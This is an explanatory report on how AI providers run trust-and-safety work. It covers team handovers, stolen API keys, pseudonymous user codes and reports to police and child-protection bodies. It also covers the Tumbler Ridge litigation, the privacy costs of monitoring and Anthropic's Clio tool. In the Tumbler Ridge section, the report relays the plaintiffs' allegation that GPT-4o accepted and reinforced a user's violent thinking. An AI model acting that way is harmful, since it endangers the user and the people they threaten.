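Companies also divide the work because it requires different specialist skills. Anthropic asks its cyber analysts to know about malware and software exploits, while it asks applicants for its access controls job to have experience with identity checks and regulation. Few people are good at both, and neither background prepares someone to assess a threat against a school.

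Dividing the work between teams can also limit access to user data. A fraud analyst, for example, can often recognise a batch of fake accounts from payment cards and sign-up times without reading any chats. A company that puts everyone in one department with the same tools may be tempted to give them all the same access, but it can avoid this by granting access one case at a time.

On balance, it makes sense to combine trust and safety with counter-abuse and keep internal security separate. Content reviewers and fraud specialists work on the same accounts and usually have to decide together whom to ban, while internal security has to be able to investigate both groups. Anthropic's arrangement seems close to this. Microsoft's experience shows that separate teams can cooperate well in a major case, though a single fake account is unlikely to get a company-wide response.

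### What goes wrong at handovers

In the case of the Swedish shop, a security engineer might revoke the stolen key and mark the case as solved. The love letters would then never reach the people who know about romance scams, and the women who received them would get no warning, even though each team had done its own job correctly.

Other failures come from timing. A counter-abuse system might close four of the man's accounts while an investigator is still looking for the other three, which would warn him. Or the case might wait in a queue until the provider deletes the messages after 30 days.

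Teams may also judge urgency differently. Security treats one key stolen from a small shop as a minor incident, but trust and safety considers the case serious if thirty women may be about to lose their savings. If security marks the case "low" before passing it on, a reviewer may not open it for days.

Three remedies deal with most of this.

A **named owner** stays responsible for a case until the company has dealt with every part of it, even if other teams do most of the work. OpenAI expects its analysts to act as "case owner" in complex verification and integrity cases. In a job ad online in March 2026, *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Frontier Abuse Enforcement*, Anthropic sought a "dedicated program owner" responsible for a whole category of misuse. A company needs both kinds of owner, because someone who oversees a thousand cases cannot follow up on each one.

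All teams should share one severity scale and rate each case by the worst harm it could cause, whichever team finds it. The highest level could cover danger to life and break-ins that are still under way, and require a response within an hour. The engineer who finds the stolen key would then have to ask what the thief was using it for before rating the case.

Everyone working on a case should use one system that shows them the same timeline, account numbers and decisions. The system can hide the conversations from staff who don't need them. It should let the case owner stop the deletion of relevant records and delay bans during an investigation.

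A shared system is of little use if nobody is available to monitor it. Anthropic's job advertisement from February 2026 mentions on-call duty across its policy and enforcement teams, and its cyber analysts may have to respond on weekends and holidays. After Storm-2139, Microsoft wrote guidance for investigators working on AI cases.

### Duties of the provider, the cloud host and the deployer

Handovers are harder between companies, which cannot easily share one case system. A cloud host runs another company's models on its own computers and sells access to those models, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on Azure. In the example, OpenAI made the model, Microsoft hosts it, and the Swedish shop is the deployer.

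| | Provider that made the model | Cloud host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the text | On its own service; through a cloud host, only if their arrangement allows it | Its software processes the text; staff access depends on the contract | Yes, if it keeps records |
| Knows the end user | Usually only on its own apps | Rarely | Usually |
| Can stop | Its own customers; some misuse through changes to the model | A customer's access to the service | One end user |
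| Should do after a theft of keys | Warn the host and look for the same thief on its own service | Close any hole in its service, block the thief, warn customers | Replace the keys and check for requests it did not send |

Contracts give deployers more responsibility than a small business might expect. Under the customer agreement quoted in Microsoft's complaint, the deployer controls end users' access and is responsible for any use that breaks the agreement. Microsoft's code of conduct also required deployers to detect fraud in how accounts are created and used, limit inputs and outputs, and provide a way to give feedback. Microsoft can suspend a deployer that doesn't fix a problem, but usually only the deployer can ban one of its end users.

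A provider also has to coordinate with the cloud services that host its models, or a person it has banned could return through one of them. Anthropic's specialist in access controls works with outside platforms to keep enforcement consistent. Its account-takeover analyst investigates stolen credentials on both Anthropic's own service and other companies' platforms.

Whether a request can be traced to whoever sent it depends partly on how the deployer logs in. In Azure, a program can use an API key or an identity from Microsoft's login service, Entra ID. Graeber explains in *Artificial authentication*, a guide from the security company Red Canary, that Azure's logs record the Entra identity, but a request made with an API key has no identity attached. Keys also keep working until someone replaces them. An Entra identity usually belongs to an employee or a program, so it still doesn't reveal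 which of the deployer's customers wrote a message.

The deployer may not have the text either. The standard logs that Graeber examined in 2024 showed customers the length of a request but not its content. To record the content, a customer had to put another Microsoft product, API Management, in front of the model and switch on detailed logging, which kept up to 8,192 bytes of each request, too little for a long conversation.

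Graeber also describes a way to detect a stolen key. The shop stores its key in a digital vault, and its software fetches the key before each request. If Azure logs a request but the vault has no record of a fetch around that time, someone probably has a copy of the key. The test would produce false alarms if the shop's software fetched the key once in the morning and reused it all day.

After a break-in, the provider has to fix the flaw, and customers may have to replace stolen keys. Attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's Azure API Management to read secrets that customers had stored in older versions of the product, according to ThreatRoundup's *Azure API Management Flaw Let Attackers Walk Off With Stored Secrets* (2026). Microsoft found the flaw on 18 November 2026 and closed it a day later. But any key the attackers had already copied kept working until the customer replaced it, so customers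 who missed the warning stayed exposed.

### Connecting a request to a person without giving a name

Companies can connect the text and the end user with a pseudonymous identifier, a code that stands for a person without giving their name. The deployer's software calculates the code and sends it with each request:

code = H(secret, customer number)

H is a one-way function, which always turns the same input into the same output but is practically impossible to reverse. The deployer does not share the secret. Customer 48213 might become "7f3a91c2", and every request from this customer would carry that code.

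Now suppose the man signs up as a customer of the Swedish shop and gets its assistant to write his letters. Without customer codes, Microsoft sees romance-scam messages mixed with thousands of delivery questions, all from one shop. It can warn the shop or suspend its service. With codes, Microsoft can see that all thirty sets of letters come from customer 7f3a91c2 and report that code to the shop. The shop can then look up the customer and close his account, without Microsoft learning his name or other customers losing the assistant.

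The secret matters because email addresses and customer numbers are easy to guess. If the shop used a well-known one-way function without a secret, anyone with a list of email addresses could calculate their codes and find the matches.

Codes from different deployers can't be compared, because each deployer uses its own secret to create them. This prevents customers from being tracked across deployers, but it also makes a scammer who uses five deployers look like five people. A scammer can also get a new code from the same deployer by opening another account, unless the deployer checks identities or links accounts. A dishonest deployer could send a different code with every request.

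Codes are also unreliable when someone steals the API key. The thief's requests don't pass through the shop's software, so the thief can leave out the code or make one up. Microsoft cannot tell whether an unfamiliar code belongs to a new customer, but the shop can find out if the host logs the codes and someone at the shop compares them with its own list.

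## When a conversation is reported to the police or a child-protection body

In a small share of cases, providers give a user's details to an outside body, because closing an account does not protect someone the user intends to hurt. US law requires providers to report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they find. They can also choose to warn the police if they believe someone is in danger, which is called a law-enforcement referral. Police and courts can demand data with a subpoena or a warrant. OpenAI counted 766 such government requests in the first half of 2026.

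### Mandatory reports of child sexual abuse material

Providers send reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the child-protection centre NCMEC, which makes them available to the police. The law does not require providers to search for CSAM, so the number of reports depends partly on how thoroughly each company searches.

Deciding whether to report child sexual abuse images takes fairly little judgement. The images are illegal, so a reviewer has to decide what a picture shows but doesn't have to predict what the user will do next.

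OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. OpenAI's total is more than eight times as high, but the comparison is almost useless for judging how the two companies' users behave. ChatGPT has many more users than Claude. It also generates pictures, so people can try to make illegal ones, while Anthropic describes searching only for material that users upload. Anthropic's searches cover its own services, but not Claude used through another company's cloud. Both companies also count reports rather than people, so one person who uploads pictures on forty different days may account for forty reports.

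Anthropic attributes 12,614 of the reports, about five in six, to matches with fingerprints of known pictures, and 2,018 to a classifier for new material. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or a child in immediate danger. These figures add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. A better classifier for new pictures could raise the total considerably without any change in what users do.

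### The account that OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Threats of violence are much harder to judge, because the same message can be a plan, a scene from a novel or an outburst. OpenAI's best-known decision of this kind concerned a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account. According to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), staff then reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not refer her to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

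She also used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who come back, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public the following year.

On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, where she shot dead a classroom assistant and five pupils aged 11 to 13 before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

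In her letter sixteen days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under its current criteria. The company had revised those criteria with outside experts "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. She does not mention whether staff then reviewed users they had already banned for violent content. If they had, they might have found this account in time to warn someone.

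In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Days later, relatives of the victims sued the company and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) reports that, according to the relatives, OpenAI did not call the police because doing so would have exposed how many conversations about violence take place on ChatGPT.

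On 2 September, students and others who were at the school filed thirty more suits. They accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

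The province itself sued on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to pay its costs from the attack, including a new school. It also wants a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI has asked a California court to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In September, its lawyers argued that any lawsuit belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In early December, a judge refused to keep the shooter's conversations entirely sealed, allowing only narrow redactions. On 7 December, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to warn anyone, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

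| | OpenAI admits | The plaintiffs allege | OpenAI denies or disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning signs | It flagged, reviewed and banned the account | It knew she was a credible threat | Staff saw no credible and imminent planning |
| The decision | It did not tell the police | Safety staff recommended calling the police and leaders overruled them | A particular executive took part in the decision |
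| The second account | It found the account only after the killings | It deactivated her first account without keeping her out | It had a system to catch returning users |
| ChatGPT's replies | She discussed violence with it | The model accepted and reinforced her violent thinking | It refused her more than 1,800 times |
| Responsibility | Altman apologised | It was negligent | It had no legal duty to warn |

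The dispute over who decided against a referral is probably the most damaging of these for OpenAI. British Columbia bases its account on whistleblowers and reporting by The Wall Street Journal. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, by the South Korean lawyer Jeong (2026), describes a denial from OpenAI that is narrower than the allegation. A company can deny that one named executive was involved without denying that staff wanted to call the police. The internal messages from that month should settle the question if the plaintiffs obtain them.

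OpenAI cites the 1,800 refusals, along with more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help, as evidence that ChatGPT behaved well. But the refusals also raise a question about OpenAI's monitoring, because a user who receives hundreds of refusals about violence ought to stand out, whatever name is on the account. She was evidently still using ChatGPT months after the ban, since the two sides disagree about whether updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. Bot Mutiny does not report how many of the refusals came after June.

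Nobody has shown that a referral would have prevented the killings. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by the shooter, according to Mother Jones (2026). A report from OpenAI might have led them to act when the earlier information had not, or it might have made no difference.

### OpenAI's revised criteria and its 200 referrals

OpenAI's earlier rule, as Gizmodo summarised it, let reviewers contact the police if a person posed an imminent threat to others. The current rule still requires an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI has relaxed the evidence needed to show it. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported, because someone may be dangerous without typing out the plan.

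That change makes sense, because a rule that requires a written plan works best against people who confide everything to a chatbot, and there is no reason to think attackers usually do. But it also gives reviewers much more discretion, since they now have to infer a plan from tone, fixation and circumstances. OpenAI has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. It sends cases with signs of serious harm to a deeper investigation that rates the risk against what OpenAI calls structured criteria, which it has not published.

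A provider can also alert people other than the police. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress, and in April it planned to let adults name a trusted contact. A parent or trusted contact can check on the user within the hour without involving the police. This helps mainly when users may harm themselves, and it could be dangerous if the user is a threat to the person notified.

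OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that this number is of little use because OpenAI did not break it down by country or type of threat, and gave no figures for arrests or for earlier quarters. Without the earlier figures, readers cannot tell whether referrals rose sharply after Tumbler Ridge, which would suggest a drastic change of policy, or only slightly.

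OpenAI also claimed that the referrals are helping disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One is about a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

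If those 54 days in custody were continuous, police arrested him around 20 June, so this referral was not one of the 200. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A reply such as "let's continue your story" would change the meaning of the message before it. The referral may well have saved a child's life, but one case is not enough to estimate how often referrals do.

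OpenAI has promised a report on community safety every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to including how many referrals it makes in each country or how many turn out to be mistaken.

### Anthropic's reports from Florida and San Francisco

*Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the arrest report of a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. According to the report, she told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office, and just after one o'clock the next night she wrote that she had got a new gun.

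Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a team of reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that court records list a felony charge dated 30 September for a written threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The charge carries a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she uses AI like a diary.

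Reviewers will see few cases clearer than a threat followed by news of a gun, and Anthropic would have been hard to defend if it had ignored the messages and she had meant them. The charge is more doubtful. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, and she was typing to a machine. A court may have to decide whether it is enough that a reviewer might read the chat. If it is, a private outburst can become a crime partly because the provider monitors chats.

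The San Francisco cases are harder to defend as emergencies. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned him. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the case from a police report that The San Francisco Standard obtained. The man said he had been joking. Police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September.

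According to the investigative reporter Boguslaw, Anthropic also refused to show the police the messages, citing internal policy. Withholding them protects some of the user's privacy, but officers cannot check the accusation or tell a joke from a threat without seeing the exact words and what came before them.

The Standard later reviewed more police records, and the San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) relays its findings. Anthropic reported threats against its staff or offices to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's support service. In all five cases, Anthropic gave police identifying details, which could include names, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its security staff doubted the threat was credible.

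In July, a user told Claude they would take explosives to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic reported this to the police the next day, and its analyst told them he did not find the threat credible. The offices were closed that week. In June, a man in Oklahoma who could not get a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma, but a security employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and took the threat seriously. The man says that Anthropic was right to report him and that he still uses Claude.

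OpenAI banned the teenager in Tumbler Ridge without reporting her, while Anthropic reported the man in Oklahoma without banning him. Either decision can be reasonable, because a ban depends on whether the user broke the rules and a referral on whether someone is in danger.

Anthropic's published policies allow both fast and slow reports. One lets the company disclose data in an emergency that could cause imminent death or physical harm. Its privacy policy is broader and allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property, with no mention of an emergency. A report that staff file the next day to record an incident fits the privacy policy much better.

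A company has an obvious conflict of interest when the threatened people are its own employees, because it reads the chat, judges the danger and makes the complaint. Boguslaw considers such reports part of a "pre-crime" approach and connects them with Anthropic's tracking of protests. But the danger to staff is real. Days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. A fair test would be whether the company reports threats against a stranger's workplace as readily as threats against its own. The Florida case shows that it sometimes does, but one case is not enough to compare the rates.

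### Should companies tell the police sooner?

Police can check things that a provider can't. They may already know that a person owns guns, that neighbours have complained, or that a school is worried. In Tumbler Ridge, they already had some of this kind of evidence. A reviewer who sees only a chat has to guess at all of this, so it is a mistake to make the provider wait until it is convinced of the danger on its own before reporting.

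Banning a user without making a referral also removes them from the only place where the company could watch them and alerts them that someone noticed, while nobody else is informed. A needless police visit is unpleasant, but it does far less harm than a missed warning, which can lead to eight deaths.

People who want a higher threshold reply that a visit can do serious harm. Officers may arrive armed at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody, and the woman in Florida could be sentenced to prison. If users learn that an angry message can lead to a visit from deputies, some of those who most need to talk to someone will stop talking to chatbots. Those users might be the easiest to help, since ChatGPT and Claude both direct users in crisis to support.

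The law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, adds that a duty to report would be hard to confine to chatbots. Technology companies also carry people's emails, text messages and stored documents, so the same reasoning would apply to nearly everything anyone writes. He accepts that in hindsight a referral would have been better than a ban alone, but he wants to judge OpenAI by its process and whether it followed its own rules. He would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and to report each year how often they give information to the authorities. If those standards look too strict, he thinks governments should develop uniform ones.

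Geist is right that the public cannot judge a threshold it has never seen, and OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals does not show what its threshold is. But publishing a threshold does not settle where it should be. OpenAI could have published its 2025 standard in full, followed it, and still not called the police.

Real attacks are so rare that almost none of the people a provider reports would have attacked anyone, whichever threshold it uses. The important measure for a change of policy is how many extra reports it takes to find one more attacker. The numbers below are invented, except for the 800 referrals, which is roughly OpenAI's current annual rate.

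| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Extra from loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals a year | 800 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| People who would have attacked | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Referrals for each such person | 200 | 1,333 | 3,600 |
| Police time at five hours each | 4,000 hours | 40,000 hours | 36,000 hours |

If police stop half of the attackers they hear about, the looser threshold would prevent one more attack a year and would require about twenty officers working full time. Many people would accept that to prevent another attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge. But police would also visit almost 7,200 more harmless people a year. If one in a hundred of those visits led to a mistaken arrest, there would be about 72 such arrests a year.

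How much evidence a referral needs depends a good deal on what the police do with it. Looking up someone's name in police records can be reasonable on weak evidence, because it takes little effort and frightens nobody, but sending armed officers requires much stronger evidence. Once a provider has sent the name, it can't choose which of these the police do, especially when the FBI forwards the name to another country.

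The rarity of attacks is also a problem for those who favor a strict threshold for reporting. Mother Jones notes that there have been only a few attacks by people who used chatbots in this way, far too few to work out which messages tend to come before one. A company that waits for "credible and imminent planning" has no statistical evidence that attackers write their plans down, so it relies on its reviewers' intuition, as it would under a looser rule.

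OpenAI has not said how many accounts it banned in 2025 for conversations as worrying as the one from Tumbler Ridge. That number would help more than any of these arguments in judging its decision not to report that one. If there were only twenty, OpenAI should plainly have referred them all. Reporting twenty thousand would have swamped the police, and in that case the Tumbler Ridge case looks obvious only because everyone now knows how it ended. The families' lawyers suspect that the number was embarrassingly large, which would make OpenAI's decision easier to understand, even if its silence looked worse as public relations.

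Until such figures exist, OpenAI's revised rule seems a reasonable compromise, because it still requires a credible and imminent risk but no longer requires an explicit plan. It would work better if referrals always contained enough of the conversation, including the replies, for an officer to disagree with the reviewer.

### Does a company that looks owe more than one that does not?

Jeong sees a paradox in which a company that checks conversations for danger can bear a heavier responsibility than one that doesn't. If a company uses software and staff to pick out dangerous conversations, a court may treat it as having control over the danger. OpenAI, for example, can be accused of ignoring a warning in June 2025 only because it checked conversations for violence.

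American law generally does not require anyone to rescue a stranger. One exception applies to people who begin to help but do it carelessly, particularly if they increase the danger or if others rely on them. OpenAI could answer that banning the account put nobody in greater danger and that no one in Tumbler Ridge was relying on its reviewers. The plaintiffs could reply that the company had told the public it reviewed threats and could report them, which may lead people to assume that someone is monitoring for threats.

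Another exception covers psychotherapists. Since a case in the 1970s, California therapists have had duties towards people whom a patient seriously threatens. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's argument that it has no such "special duty to warn", which for therapists depends on a threat against a readily identifiable person. The comparison favours OpenAI in some respects. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge danger and sees perhaps thirty people a week. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its reviewer may have seen only a few pages of text. But the families' complaint concerns one person whom staff had already singled out, not all of those users.

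OpenAI's other defence is that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral. Jeong points out that OpenAI set this threshold itself, so not meeting it doesn't prove that the company had no legal duty to act. The court would have to decide whether the threshold was careful enough.

A ruling against OpenAI could lead some companies to look at fewer chats, for example by letting software ban people without any employee reading the conversation, or by moving customers to systems where staff can't see the text. Others might report nearly everything, since a call to the police costs the company little and an unreported threat could cost it a fortune. Reporting nearly everything seems likelier for the big consumer services, because a provider that stopped looking would face public anger after the next attack, and the attacker could still use its models. It would also be bad for users,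 who would be reported to the police to protect the company from liability.

A company that avoided learning about dangerous chats would still not be fully protected from lawsuits. The plaintiffs also argue that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product that accepted and strengthened violent thinking. That claim is about how the model answered, so OpenAI would face it even if it had never flagged a chat.

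The rule for CSAM has the same paradox, because a company must report the material it knows about but doesn't have to look for it. Large providers search anyway. But an illegal image is itself proof of a crime, whereas judging a threat means predicting whether someone will act on it. A company that makes thousands of these predictions a year will sometimes be wrong, even if it is careful.

In South Korea, according to Jeong, no statute requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime, and product liability law covers only movable goods, which probably excludes cloud services. A company that doesn't report a chat could still be accused of negligence. But if it hands one over voluntarily, it may break privacy law unless it can prove that a life was in urgent danger.

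Jeong proposes that companies settle in advance who makes the decision and how to weigh a threat's target, detail and urgency, and then keep a record that nobody can alter. This fits well with Geist's wish to judge companies by their process. Lawmakers could protect a provider that follows a published and adequate procedure, even if it misjudges a case, and hold it liable if it ignores the procedure. They would also have to require large providers to do some minimum amount of monitoring, or the safest course for a provider would still be not to monitor. Under such a rule, the dispute over Tumbler Ridge would depend on whether OpenAI's leaders overruled the staff whose job it was to decide, which a court can establish.

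## What monitoring costs users in privacy and how the cost can be reduced

Monitoring also affects people whom the provider never bans or reports. An employee may read a conversation the user thought was private. The stored text may leak, a court or government may obtain it, or the company may use it for a new purpose. Some people who know this may stop asking about abortion, debts or a violent husband. Each harm needs its own remedy. For example, deleting text after a week limits what a thief can steal but doesn't help a user whose chat an employee read on the second day.

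### When a stranger reads the conversation

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email or social media posts. Yet nearly half had discussed health with a chatbot, and more than a third had discussed their finances. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all interviewees shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. One interviewee had talked to a chatbot a lot while grieving for their father.

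The law professor Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). The companies behind all five reserve the right to have people read users' chats, but in February 2026 only Gemini's interface warned users about this.

OpenAI's transparency page doesn't include the number of conversations its employees read, so outsiders can only estimate this harm. In the invented service with 100 million conversations a day, two good automatic checks sent reviewers 1,000 harmless conversations daily, or 365,000 a year. That is one in every 100,000 conversations. If false alarms were random, someone who has 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 1% chance each year of a reviewer reading one of them.

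False alarms are more common for some kinds of request than others. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A nurse who asks about overdoses is probably much more likely to be wrongly flagged than someone who asks for recipes. A more precise classifier sends fewer harmless conversations to reviewers, which protects users' privacy and saves reviewers' time.

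### Leaks and new uses

Stored chats have leaked through open databases, sharing features and exposed login credentials, according to the second part of Christakis' *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (June 2026). These incidents are a reason to keep fewer chats, but they don't show how much risk monitoring adds, because consumer apps store most conversations anyway so that users can return to them. Monitoring adds more risk when the abuse log is the only copy, as it can be for a business that uses an API or a user who has deleted a chat.

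The company may also find new uses for the text. All five companies in Christakis' comparison train models on consumer chats by default. At two or more of them, clicking thumbs up or down on a reply can allow training on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. If a user has the memory feature on, OpenAI can use past chats to choose which ads to show.

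The danger is that a company that has the text in its abuse logs can change its policy later, though none of this establishes that companies use those logs for advertising. Christakis wants separate settings for safety, analytics and training, so that a user can refuse training while the company keeps its safety checks.

### Requests from governments and courts

According to Stanford CIS (2026), US law treats prompts and replies as the "contents" of electronic communications, the same category as the text of an email. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows the company to disclose user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

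The table shows how many requests OpenAI received in three six-month periods. Non-content requests are for details such as a name, email address or payment record, while content requests are for prompts, replies or files.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

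Content requests rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, probably in part because ChatGPT use grew. They are still few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI doesn't grant every request. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2025 records that it disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests, 62 of 75 content requests and one of ten emergency requests. The content disclosures concerned 84 accounts. These figures exclude national security requests, because US law lets companies publish the number of those only as a range. OpenAI's range for the period was 0–249.

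Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists far fewer for the same period, with 20 non-content, two content and no emergency requests. Governments also asked Anthropic seven times to preserve data, covering 29 accounts in total. The company must then keep the data while the agency seeks a court's permission to see it, even if the user tries to delete it.

A count of requests also may not show how many people each one affects. A reverse-prompt warrant asks for everyone who typed a particular prompt, without naming a suspect. OpenAI has received at least one, according to IAPP's *The Battle Over Your Chatbot Logs*. Monitoring may make these warrants easier to meet, because a provider that can search millions of chats for a scammer's script can also search them for a question about abortion pills.

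The largest known disclosure came from a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for copied text. OpenAI called the order an "overreach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, but the judge declined to reconsider it at that stage.

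The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement. On 9 October 2025 the court approved the change, which ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*). The logs already saved remained available for the case, and OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged (Willison, 2025, *23rd October 2025*).

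In December the court ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports a March order for another 88 million logs, for a total of 108 million. OpenAI had to remove identifying details, but people often describe their lives in chats, so removing a name does not always make the text anonymous.

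These logs came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, and almost none of the users had anything to do with the lawsuit. For four months, users who deleted a chat could not rely on OpenAI to erase it within the usual period. This one lawsuit exposed far more conversations than all the police requests in the table.

**Human review and legal privilege.** A provider's right to read chats can also weaken a user's position in court. In the criminal case Heppner, Judge Rakoff refused to recognize a privilege that would have kept a defendant's AI chats from the prosecution. One reason, according to JD Supra's *The Bot in the Witness Box*, is that most consumer terms let the company train on inputs or have people review them. Christakis notes that another ruling, Warner, conflicts with Heppner on whether people who use an AI tool lose the protection for material they prepare for a lawsuit.

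### Do people stop asking sensitive questions?

The best evidence on this comes from *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), which is based on interviews with 18 people who had used chatbots for sexual and reproductive health, half of them in states that ban abortion. Nine worried that the government could access or monitor such conversations. Some feared that a sensitive keyword, combined with their location, would trigger a flag. Fear of asking about abortion was more common in the states with bans.

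Yet most participants felt comfortable discussing other reproductive health topics, and some asked about abortion anyway. One participant in a state with a ban gave a chatbot her location to find a clinic for a friend. Others left out their names, ages or medical details, which gives them some protection but can make the advice worse.

The researchers recruited only people who already used chatbots for these questions, so they could not have found anyone too afraid to do so. Eighteen interviews are also too few to measure how common the fear is. The participants mostly feared the government, so a promise that fewer employees would read their chats might not reassure them.

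Other research gives indirect support. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), several people who tried a privacy panel said they had become more careful about what they typed. They talked about removing private details rather than giving up questions. *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, found that some people posted less often and expressed fewer emotions once they knew someone was monitoring their social media. But social media posts have an audience anyway, so chatbot users may react differently.

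Despite privacy fears, a third of users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, according to Spread Privacy's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026. Spread Privacy is the blog of DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products and benefits from attention to privacy.

A provider could measure the effect better than interviews can by comparing how often people ask about abortion or violence before and after a widely reported police referral. If it had a tool that counted topics and reported only totals, it could do this without anyone reading the chats.

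### How Clio finds patterns without showing anyone the chats

Anthropic built such a tool in 2024. It called the tool Clio and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. For research, Clio works in four steps:

1. **Extract attributes.** A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, in two sentences at most and without names.
2. **Group similar conversations.** Another program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, and Clio groups those that are close together.
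3. **Describe the groups.** A model reads a sample of the answers in each group, compares them with answers from neighbouring groups, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
4. **Remove small or identifying groups.** Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes those that contain private information.

The grouping uses a standard method called k-means. Let xᵢ be the list of numbers for conversation i, and let c(i) be the centre of the group it belongs to. The program looks for k centres that make the total squared distance small:

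total = ‖x₁ − c(1)‖² + ‖x₂ − c(2)‖² + … + ‖xₙ − c(n)‖²

K-means assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps the number of groups, k, secret because a spammer could use it to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed.

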